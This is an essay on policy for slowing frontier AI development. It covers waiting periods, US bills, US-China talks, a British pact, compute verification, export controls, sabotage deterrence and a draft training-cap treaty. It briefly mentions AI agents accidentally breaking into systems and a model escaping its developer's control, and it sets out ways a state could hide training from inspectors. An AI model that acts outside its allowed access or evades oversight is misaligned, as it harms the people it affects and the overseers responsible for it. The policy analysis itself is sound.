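Slowing AI development also delays any benefits. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures and cheap robotic labour. *Hyperdimensional* supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, but warns that policies aimed at recursive self-improvement could "pathologize the use of AI to improve AI" and slow medical progress.

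This objection is much stronger against some measures than others. A pause on all advanced development would keep better models from medical researchers for as long as it lasted. The waiting period lets them use each new model immediately and only delays later ones. In the example with a 60-day wait, the fourth model comes 75 days late. If it would have saved 1,000 lives a day, the delay would lead to 75,000 deaths, and the wait would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe enough to outweigh them. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, lowering that chance by less than one in 10,000 would be enough. The comparison therefore depends mostly on whether the extra time makes AI safer, which nobody has measured.

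Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend preparing now so that the government could slow AI development later. The government would lose little by building the means to check what developers do, even if the danger turned out to be small. If it waited for proof of the danger before starting, building them might take years.

Other critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, so a 14-day wait for each generation would delay that moment by 84 days. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would produce a more serious delay of 12 to 18 months. He counts every day of waiting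 as a full day of delay, but research would continue with older models, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, also thinks the proposed waits are too short, and says nothing in the plan would "stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". The example of the four models supports him. Sanders wants to stop development completely, and compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where the driver should "hit the brakes" rather than ease off the accelerator.

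Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. As thezvi points out, the essay doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would find out he was wrong. It also leaves open whether he would support a pause that every country joined.

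### What Congress could pass

The new Congress that meets in January 2027 is more likely to act than the last one. Democrats won at least 250 of 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Wiblin thinks this is probably possible, since several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have pressed for action on AI.

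The president's veto is a bigger obstacle. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to vote against him. Public opinion might persuade some of them. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

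Lawmakers have produced several bills, most of them aimed at stopping dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt a model's deployment. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would make companies report incidents and plan responses ranging from a slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Lieu criticised the government for having to rely on an export law in the Fable 5 case.

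Wiblin expects the broadest support for better protection against theft, stronger export controls and perhaps protection for whistleblowers. These are mostly safety duties, so the bills most likely to survive a veto may do little to slow development. Congress could also attach AI measures to larger must-pass bills, which are harder for a president to veto.

### Should federal law override state law?

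In 2025, Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei opposed this as "far too blunt an instrument" because it would have stopped the states from acting without setting a national policy. Trump later signed an order meant to curtail state AI laws. Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to add stricter rules in most areas.

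Companies prefer a single national law because fifty different reporting forms would add work without making anyone safer, and would burden small companies most. thezvi accepts this argument for everyday matters such as labelling AI-generated content, but not for frontier models. Rubenstein (2026) goes further in *The Myth of Inevitability*, arguing that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress does not act.

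Speed limits would work better as a national law than as separate state laws. If California imposed a 60-day wait on the developers based there, a company could move its research to Texas, and a court might decide that the state had gone too far in regulating a national industry. State laws are still useful while Congress is deadlocked, because they can test the reporting and evaluation rules that a later speed limit would depend on. A federal law that overrode them without setting a speed limit would not slow the race and would reduce the information available about it.

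## Can rival states restrain each other?

If Congress set a speed limit, it would bind developers in the United States but not in China, so opponents of slowing down object that it would only hand the lead to a rival. Amodei supports speed limits, but his *Policy on the AI Exponential* contains one of the strongest statements of this fear. He imagines a country with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on weapons. Even a rival only three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make dictatorships permanent.

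If he is right, Congress could later tighten a speed limit that proved too loose, but it could not undo a decisive Chinese lead. The objection is serious, though a catastrophe caused by haste would be just as permanent and would also harm the country that won the race.

### How much caution a lead can pay for

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap in chips may be wider. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, although he was defending his government's policy at the time.

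Suppose American developers lead by seven months and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the Americans stopped completely, their lead would be gone in seven months. At half speed it would last 14 months, and at three-quarters speed 28 months. They could therefore slow down somewhat for a year or two without losing the lead, but they would lose it if they followed the common rule in Gan's model, which adds 51 months.

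This calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and research and would probably slow down too if there were less to copy. But if someone stole an American model, the lead could disappear immediately.

No single American company can use the country's lead over China to be more cautious, because its closest competitors are also American. A national limit on the pace of AI development would let them all be more cautious together. The lead is therefore a better argument for a moderate national rule than against one, as long as someone monitors how fast the gap closes.

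### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November.

The White House calls its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry calls them the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump claimed that Xi liked the new term. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.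 The name could matter if the two sides ever draft rules, because rules for "super intelligence" might cover only models that nobody has built yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two governments had confirmed that the next session of their AI dialogue would be on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There seems to be no public confirmation that it took place.

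Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen that a human must be involved in any major military operation. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

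The incident channel's more obvious use is to explain accidents that could look like attacks. An American company's AI agents might, for example, break into a Chinese power station by accident, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

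玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wants the channel to have deadlines and consequences for governments that fail to report. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* argues that without reports there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. A shared record could eventually help both governments agree on when to slow down, but the channel itself would not slow anyone down. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

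### The British proposal for a global pact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, called for an international agreement on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt it as a "Manchester Compact" under British leadership. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public good.

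None of the four limits how fast AI is developed. The principle of human control could do so if governments agreed that it forbids AI from building its own successors without people. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Burnham a reason to want such an agreement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute also said it was highly uncertain whether AI would outrun human control.

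The timetable is slow. G20 leaders would sign the compact in Manchester on 27 or 28 November 2027, and Burnham admits that the world can't wait for that summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the institute would propose technical standards before the G20's meeting in Miami in December 2026.

Burnham also needs the United States to agree. Trump told the United Nations in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Ya Libnan reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Burnham's call, but a company can't sign an agreement on its government's behalf.

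More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, have backed a Finnish-led declaration that demands human control and mandatory testing of frontier models before release. The United States and China have not backed it, and neither had the UK when Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* described the declaration. The signatories could still keep untested models out of their own markets. That would give American developers a reason to test more, but it would not stop them from training new models as fast as before.

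### What inspectors could count

A limit on speed needs verification, because each government would otherwise suspect the other of continuing in secret. Inspectors can't easily see how capable a hidden model is, so most proposals count what training requires. The number of calculations in a training run is roughly

chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

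Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers typically achieve about 40% of that in training. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in 29 days.

An inspector would start by counting chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so production and customs records would cover most new ones. Chips already in use are harder to count. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Even Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Congress that he believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain'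 through export curbs*.

A trusted server could help to show where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the answer. Signals in a cable travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within five milliseconds of the message being sent must be within 500 km of the server. The chip can delay its answer to seem farther away, but it can't seem nearer unless someone has copied its secret key. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software for locating its chips, but the software is optional, and an owner who wanted to hide a chip's location would not install it.

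Next, the inspector would look for data centres. With cooling, 100,000 H100s use roughly 140 megawatts, and satellite images and electricity records can reveal a site of that size. An estimate of the site's computing power based on its electricity use could be badly wrong, since the building might contain ordinary servers, or newer chips that do more work with the same power. A thousand H100s use only about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand American homes, and could be hidden in a factory.

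The last step, finding out what the chips did, is the hardest. A developer could save copies of a model throughout its training, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of the run to check that the results match. If 1% of the pieces were false, checking 300 would reveal at least one false piece 95% of the time. However, chips round numbers slightly differently, so even honest results don't match exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a way to check a model's answers despite this difficulty. From about 300 pieces of text, the method can almost always detect that a provider used a compressed version of the promised model. But inspectors can use such methods only on work they know about.

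Devices attached to AI chips could help reveal undeclared training by recording how data moves between the chips. But training is becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because more of it now consists of letting a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and much of that looks like serving customers.

| What to check | Who could check it | Main source of error | What could stay hidden | Does it work today? |
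|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Factory inspectors and customs officers | Smuggling and incomplete records | Chips sold before counting began | Largely, for new chips from factories that cooperate |
| Location of chips | The manufacturer or an inspector | Slow connections | Older or disconnected chips | Partly |
| Power use | Intelligence agencies and grid operators | Other computing, and more efficient chips | Small sites | Yes, for very large sites |
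| Declared training runs | Inspectors with access to saved copies | Differences in rounding | Undeclared runs | In research, not between rival states |
| All use of the chips | Monitoring devices | Training that resembles ordinary use | Chips with no device | Not yet |
| What staff know | Interviewers and whistleblower offices | Fear and false reports | Small, loyal teams | Yes, but unevenly |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check whether states are complying with an agreement. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people. If each had a 50% chance of noticing a secret project and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But they might not fail independently, because a government that kept a whole site secret and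 chose its staff for their loyalty could defeat most of them at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against determined cheats.

With today's methods, two governments could probably detect a new site with 100,000 chips, but they probably couldn't tell whether each developer was keeping to a 60-day waiting period. Checking that would require evaluators embedded at the developers. A limit on training compute is cruder, but rivals could check it much sooner.

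Either would need expert staff. The US government's centre for AI standards gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

### Export controls that preserve a lead

Amodei prefers to keep democracies ahead. He thinks US export controls are a major reason for the American lead, and wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines with each other while denying them to adversaries. Other countries could join this coalition if they met its standards. A longer lead could also give developers in the coalition more time to be careful.

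US controls on China's access to computing power are already strict. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres where they rent computing power. Gulf News reports that the new restrictions have slowed the development of some Chinese models.

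The main objection is that controls push China to make its own chips and give it less reason to cooperate. Some evidence supports this. Alibaba is training its next model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. China has ordered few H200s and has threatened countermeasures against the latest rules. The coalition is also less united than Amodei would like. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. The Dutch foreign minister opposes a US bill that would further restrict sales of such machines to China, according to an El Balad report citing the South China Morning Post.

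Supporters can reply that China would want its own chips anyway, and that Trump and Xi still promised closer cooperation on AI three days after the latest restrictions. This answers part of the objection, but export controls slow only the country that can't buy the chips. They make the race safer only if the leader uses its extra time to be careful, and Amodei's coalition would not require that. Foreign inspectors would also find it harder to count chips made in Chinese factories if the two countries later wanted a treaty.

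### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that no major power would let another build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state would first spy on the project, then secretly interfere with the training, then openly launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from an all-out bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

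The threat of destroying a secret project can deter a state even if its rival's spying is imperfect. Suppose the state would gain 30 if the project succeeded and lose 70 if the rival destroyed it. A 31% chance that the rival would find and destroy the project would be enough to give the state an expected loss.

A state that relies on sabotage can attack the wrong target. Suppose one in 100 large training runs is a real bid for dominance, and spies recognise 90% of those but also wrongly suspect 5% of the harmless ones. More than five out of six of the runs they suspected would be harmless. A dangerous training run may look like any other until it is finished, unlike a nuclear missile launch, which is a distinct event. A state might also hide its project better, or attack early for fear that it would soon be unable to.

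Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states make the situation more predictable by stating which steps they would take before resorting to bombs, building data centres away from cities and letting others verify more of what they do. These are sensible precautions. The incident channel could help for the same reason, since a state might mistake a stray AI agent in a power station's computers for the start of a sabotage campaign. However, states that can verify more of what their rivals do have less need to restrain them by threatening sabotage.

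A milder threat is to start racing again. Fudenberg and Koh show that the prospect of both sides racing later can give each a reason to hold back now. Their results are about firms, but they think the same might apply to the United States and China. If a government wrongly accused its rival of cheating and resumed racing, it would end the slowdown but would not start a war.

### A treaty that limits training

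*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitors those above 10²². The ban's threshold is a tenth of the AI Act's, so it would stop the training of new frontier models. People could keep using current AI that is safe.

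Countries would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and let inspectors monitor its use. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the cap. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Such research needs little equipment, so inspectors would depend largely on interviews and whistleblowers.

The main objection to any such treaty is that cheating becomes more valuable when everyone else holds back. Scher and colleagues try to make cheating slow. A secret project with 1,000 H100 chips could break the cap in a month, but it would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ calculations, a scale that some frontier models have already exceeded. With 10,000 chips it would need about nine and a half months, and with 140,000 only three weeks. Those chip counts are the low and middle estimates of how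 many chips smugglers took into China in a single year. The smuggled chips are probably scattered, and so less useful for one large training run, but a government could gather them. The treaty would therefore need a much better count of existing chips than anyone has today. The cap would also have to fall as training methods improved.

The political obstacle is at least as large. Ed Davey, the leader of the UK's Liberal Democrats, supports a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI, with an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. But The Straits Times quotes Chan as calling an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist yet. They wrote their draft agreement partly to guide research on how one could work.

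Governments could begin with a smaller agreement that sets no cap. The United States and China could tell each other where their largest data centres are and give notice of training runs above an agreed size. Each could compare these declarations with what it already knows from satellites and spies. Some secrets would still leak to the other side, which developers and armed forces would dislike. But both governments would learn how accurate their counts are before having to rely on them.

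## Do remedies for one problem worsen the other?

Some remedies for one problem do worsen the other. For example, a merger of all the developers would end the race between them but leave every deployer with one supplier. Many claims about how a remedy for one problem affects the other are inferences, because researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately.

| Remedy | What it could improve | What it could worsen |
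|---|---|---|
| Fewer developers | Less racing (finding from formal models) | More dependence on each developer (inference) |
| Open publication | No prize for leading (finding from a formal model, for an ideal case) | More deployers on one base model (inference) |
| Shared tests and safeguards | No advantage from neglecting safety (argument) | The same blind spot in every model (inference) |
| A merged or national project | No race at home (argument) | One base model for everyone (inference) |
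| Access limits | Slower spread of dangerous abilities (argument) | Deployers lose a model without warning (happened in June 2026) |

### Fewer developers

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53% when two developers race instead of three. This result assumes that an extra developer adds no danger unless it makes the others hurry. When Gan instead gives each developer its own fixed amount of danger, adding a developer does not always make them race harder, but it still raises the total risk, up to the five developers that Gan tried.

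The model does not include what deployers lose when a supplier disappears, but the variance formula for AI traders gives a rough idea. With deployers split evenly among suppliers, going from three suppliers to two raises the variance of the number of deployers that fail together by 50% if the suppliers' failures are unrelated, as outages usually are. For wrong answers, Chen measured an average correlation of 0.46 between different developers' models on standard tests. At that correlation, the variance rises by only 14%.

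Losing a third developer therefore does little to reduce deployers' protection against shared mistakes, which was already small. The remedies conflict mainly over outages, withdrawals and prices. They conflict even less if deployers can use older models, since developers are racing only to build the most capable ones. For example, two developers could compete at the frontier while ten other companies sold models a year behind, and a hospital could keep one of those models in reserve for its booking system.

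Remedies for dependence can also worsen the race between developers. If a competition authority split a large developer in two to give customers more choice, it might add a competitor.

### Open publication

Gan found that developers would slow to the pace a common rule would set if they all published their discoveries about capability immediately. They could still train separate models, so deployers would not have to share one base model. But developers who all knew the same methods would probably build models that make more of the same mistakes.

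Publishing the models themselves would more directly lead deployers to rely on the same ones, because a company that can download a good model has less reason to train its own. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run one open-weight model through ten hosting companies, each serving 100 hospitals. An outage at one host cuts off access to the model for 100 hospitals, but a blind spot in the model affects all 1,000.

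On the other hand, a downloaded model still works after its supplier stops providing it. If Claude Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the US government could still have ordered deployers to stop using it, but it would first have had to find them. That difficulty would help a hospital that relied on the model, but it would be a serious problem if the model really were dangerous.

Open weights also slow the race less than publication does in Gan's model. A developer can release a finished AI model but keep its methods secret, and so keep its lead in building the next one. Foreign rivals could also download the released model. Open weights are therefore easier to justify as a backup for deployers than as a way to slow developers.

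### Shared standards, tests and safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of the competitive disadvantage of investing in safety. A shared standard that every company has to meet removes that disadvantage. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the private regulator of US stockbrokers, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). They expect to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027. The companies have argued over whether it should test models itself or leave that to others, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026).

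*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) observes that the AI industry already treats good results on standardised tests as evidence of safety. If every developer adjusted its model until it passed the same tests, a danger missing from those tests could remain in all the models. Such a danger would be less likely to go unnoticed by several independent testers.

The launch of Fable 5 gives this some support. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own staff had together tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. But another group, Amazon's researchers, found the weakness that led to the model's suspension.

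Shared safeguards carry a similar risk. If every developer used the same classifier to block dangerous requests, a method of evading it on one model might work on all of them, although a single fix could also protect them all.

Developers could avoid much of this by sharing requirements but not tests. They might all have to show that their models don't help novices make biological weapons, while different laboratories designed the tests and kept them secret. The results would be harder to compare. Developers would also look for the most lenient laboratory, so the standards body should assign one to each developer.

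Standards could also reduce the number of suppliers. Meta and Nvidia oppose the planned body because they think it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors, according to Infobae. Sharing safety research may not end the race. Fudenberg and Koh found that, in one version of their model, firms can keep racing even if safety research advances almost as fast as capability can.

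### One merged or national project

In October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees about three ways the race might end, as reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Infobae describes them. An international agency could inspect the most powerful models, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. The leading developers could merge into one organisation, an idea he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis. Or one company could get so far ahead that it cut its rivals off from chips, an outcome he called terrible. He seems to prefer the agency, but Huxiu reports that he said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind in the meantime.

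Security is one of the main arguments for a merger. In "IV. The Project", an essay in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading American developers will merge under government control because start-ups cannot withstand foreign espionage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing models. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a government could help several companies.

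Separate developers may also find it harder to coordinate on maintaining high safety standards. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, accepts this.

Forethought, a research organisation, gives the fullest analysis of whether Western countries should have a single AGI project. It expects that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies anyway.

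Combining all the West's chips could ease or worsen the race with China. It might extend the West's lead and leave more time to pause later. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a national project could bring the growth of computing power forward by two years. But China might respond by combining its own developers. And a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop when stopping mattered most.

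Forethought objects mainly that a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose the project's misconduct, and the project would have little reason to sell its best models widely. It would also work so closely with the government that the two might stop checking each other. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but it stresses how uncertain this is and says that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

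Forethought does not discuss deployers' dependence on one model, and one of its suggestions could increase that dependence. To limit the project's power, it suggests restricting the project to pre-training and testing models, while private companies fine-tune and sell them. Customers could then choose between sellers, and an outage at one seller would not stop the others. But every product would be built on the same base model and would share any blind spots from its pre-training. Inspectors would at least have only one base model to examine.

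Under Gan's formula, a single developer would move at the same pace as three developers bound by a common rule, which suggests that a merger isn't necessary to slow development. A merger does have one advantage in that it leaves no domestic rival to cheat. Under a common rule, a developer that secretly sped up would still improve its chance of winning the prize. If embedded evaluators can catch such cheating, the common rule seems better, because deployers keep three suppliers. Forethought suggests a similar arrangement, in which several projects continue but need a central body's approval to train much more capable AI.

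### Access limits and delayed releases

Delaying a model's release and withdrawing it later can both keep a dangerous ability from spreading, but a withdrawal also disrupts deployers who already rely on the model. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, no hospital or bank lost a system, because none had built anything on it yet. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 the same day it received the government's order, deployers had to replace the model in every product that relied on it. The remedies therefore conflict mostly when a model is withdrawn, and governments can reduce that conflict by raising their objections before a release.

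Greenberg Traurig warned that the order was especially important for companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. It advised them to check which models their products call and what happens when one is unavailable. Waiting a few weeks before adopting a new model would have spared a deployer this disruption, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days.

Advance notice of a model's withdrawal would help deployers most, but it would also give criminals more time to exploit the weakness that prompted the withdrawal. A government could instead order the developer to block the dangerous use immediately and give deployers 30 days before they lost access to the rest of the model. Anthropic now does something similar with individual requests. When its safeguards block a request to Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic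 Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. If a model had escaped its developer's control, blocking one use would not be enough, and an immediate shutdown would be worth the disruption.

### Does racing cause monoculture?

The race between developers probably makes their models more alike, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. A developer in a hurry has good reason to copy methods that worked for a rival instead of trying new ones. Ross and colleagues, like Spiro, suspect that capable models behave alike because their data and training methods are similar, but they did not test this, and it could happen without a race.

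A developer that has fallen behind could also catch up faster by training on answers from the leader's model, but its own model might then learn the leader's mistakes too. The more a developer loses by being behind, the stronger its incentive to do this.

Deployers add to the dependence on shared models by choosing the most capable one. If they all switch whenever a new model takes the lead, most of them will be using the same model at any given time. Those that choose the runner-up may still be exposed to the same mistakes, since capable models tend to make similar errors. However, a close race gives deployers more good models to choose from than they would have if one developer won decisively.

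These customers are also a large part of the prize that developers race for, so a rule that spreads them among developers could slow the race by shrinking that prize. In Gan's model, cutting the prize from half to a quarter of the industry's value slows the three developers about as much as halving the benefit of a head start. Gan did not study diversity rules.

### Measures that could help with both

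A cap on any one developer's market share could discourage racing, much as a windfall clause would. In the example of developers A and B, suppose a cap limited a lone racer to 60 of the 100 available and left 40 for its rival. Neither developer would then gain by racing while the other slowed down. A developer that slowed down alone would expect 32 instead of 16, but it would expect 40 if it raced too, so A would still have to trust B to slow down. A cap might also draw more of the weaker developers into the race by guaranteeing them sales.

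An enforceable common rule on pace avoids that difficulty because it doesn't depend on trust. It would also free computing power for customers. In Gan's model, the share that serves them rises from 45% to about 95% when the three developers follow such a rule. Each developer might then have enough spare capacity to take on a rival's customers during an outage, which would make a reserve model much more useful. A law that sets the pace could also require developers to keep an older model running as a fallback whenever they withdraw a new one. It would avoid most of the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

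Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of AI research by 15 January 2027, according to Huxiu. The company could use the framework to tell deployers how much notice they would get before losing a model, and which model would replace it.
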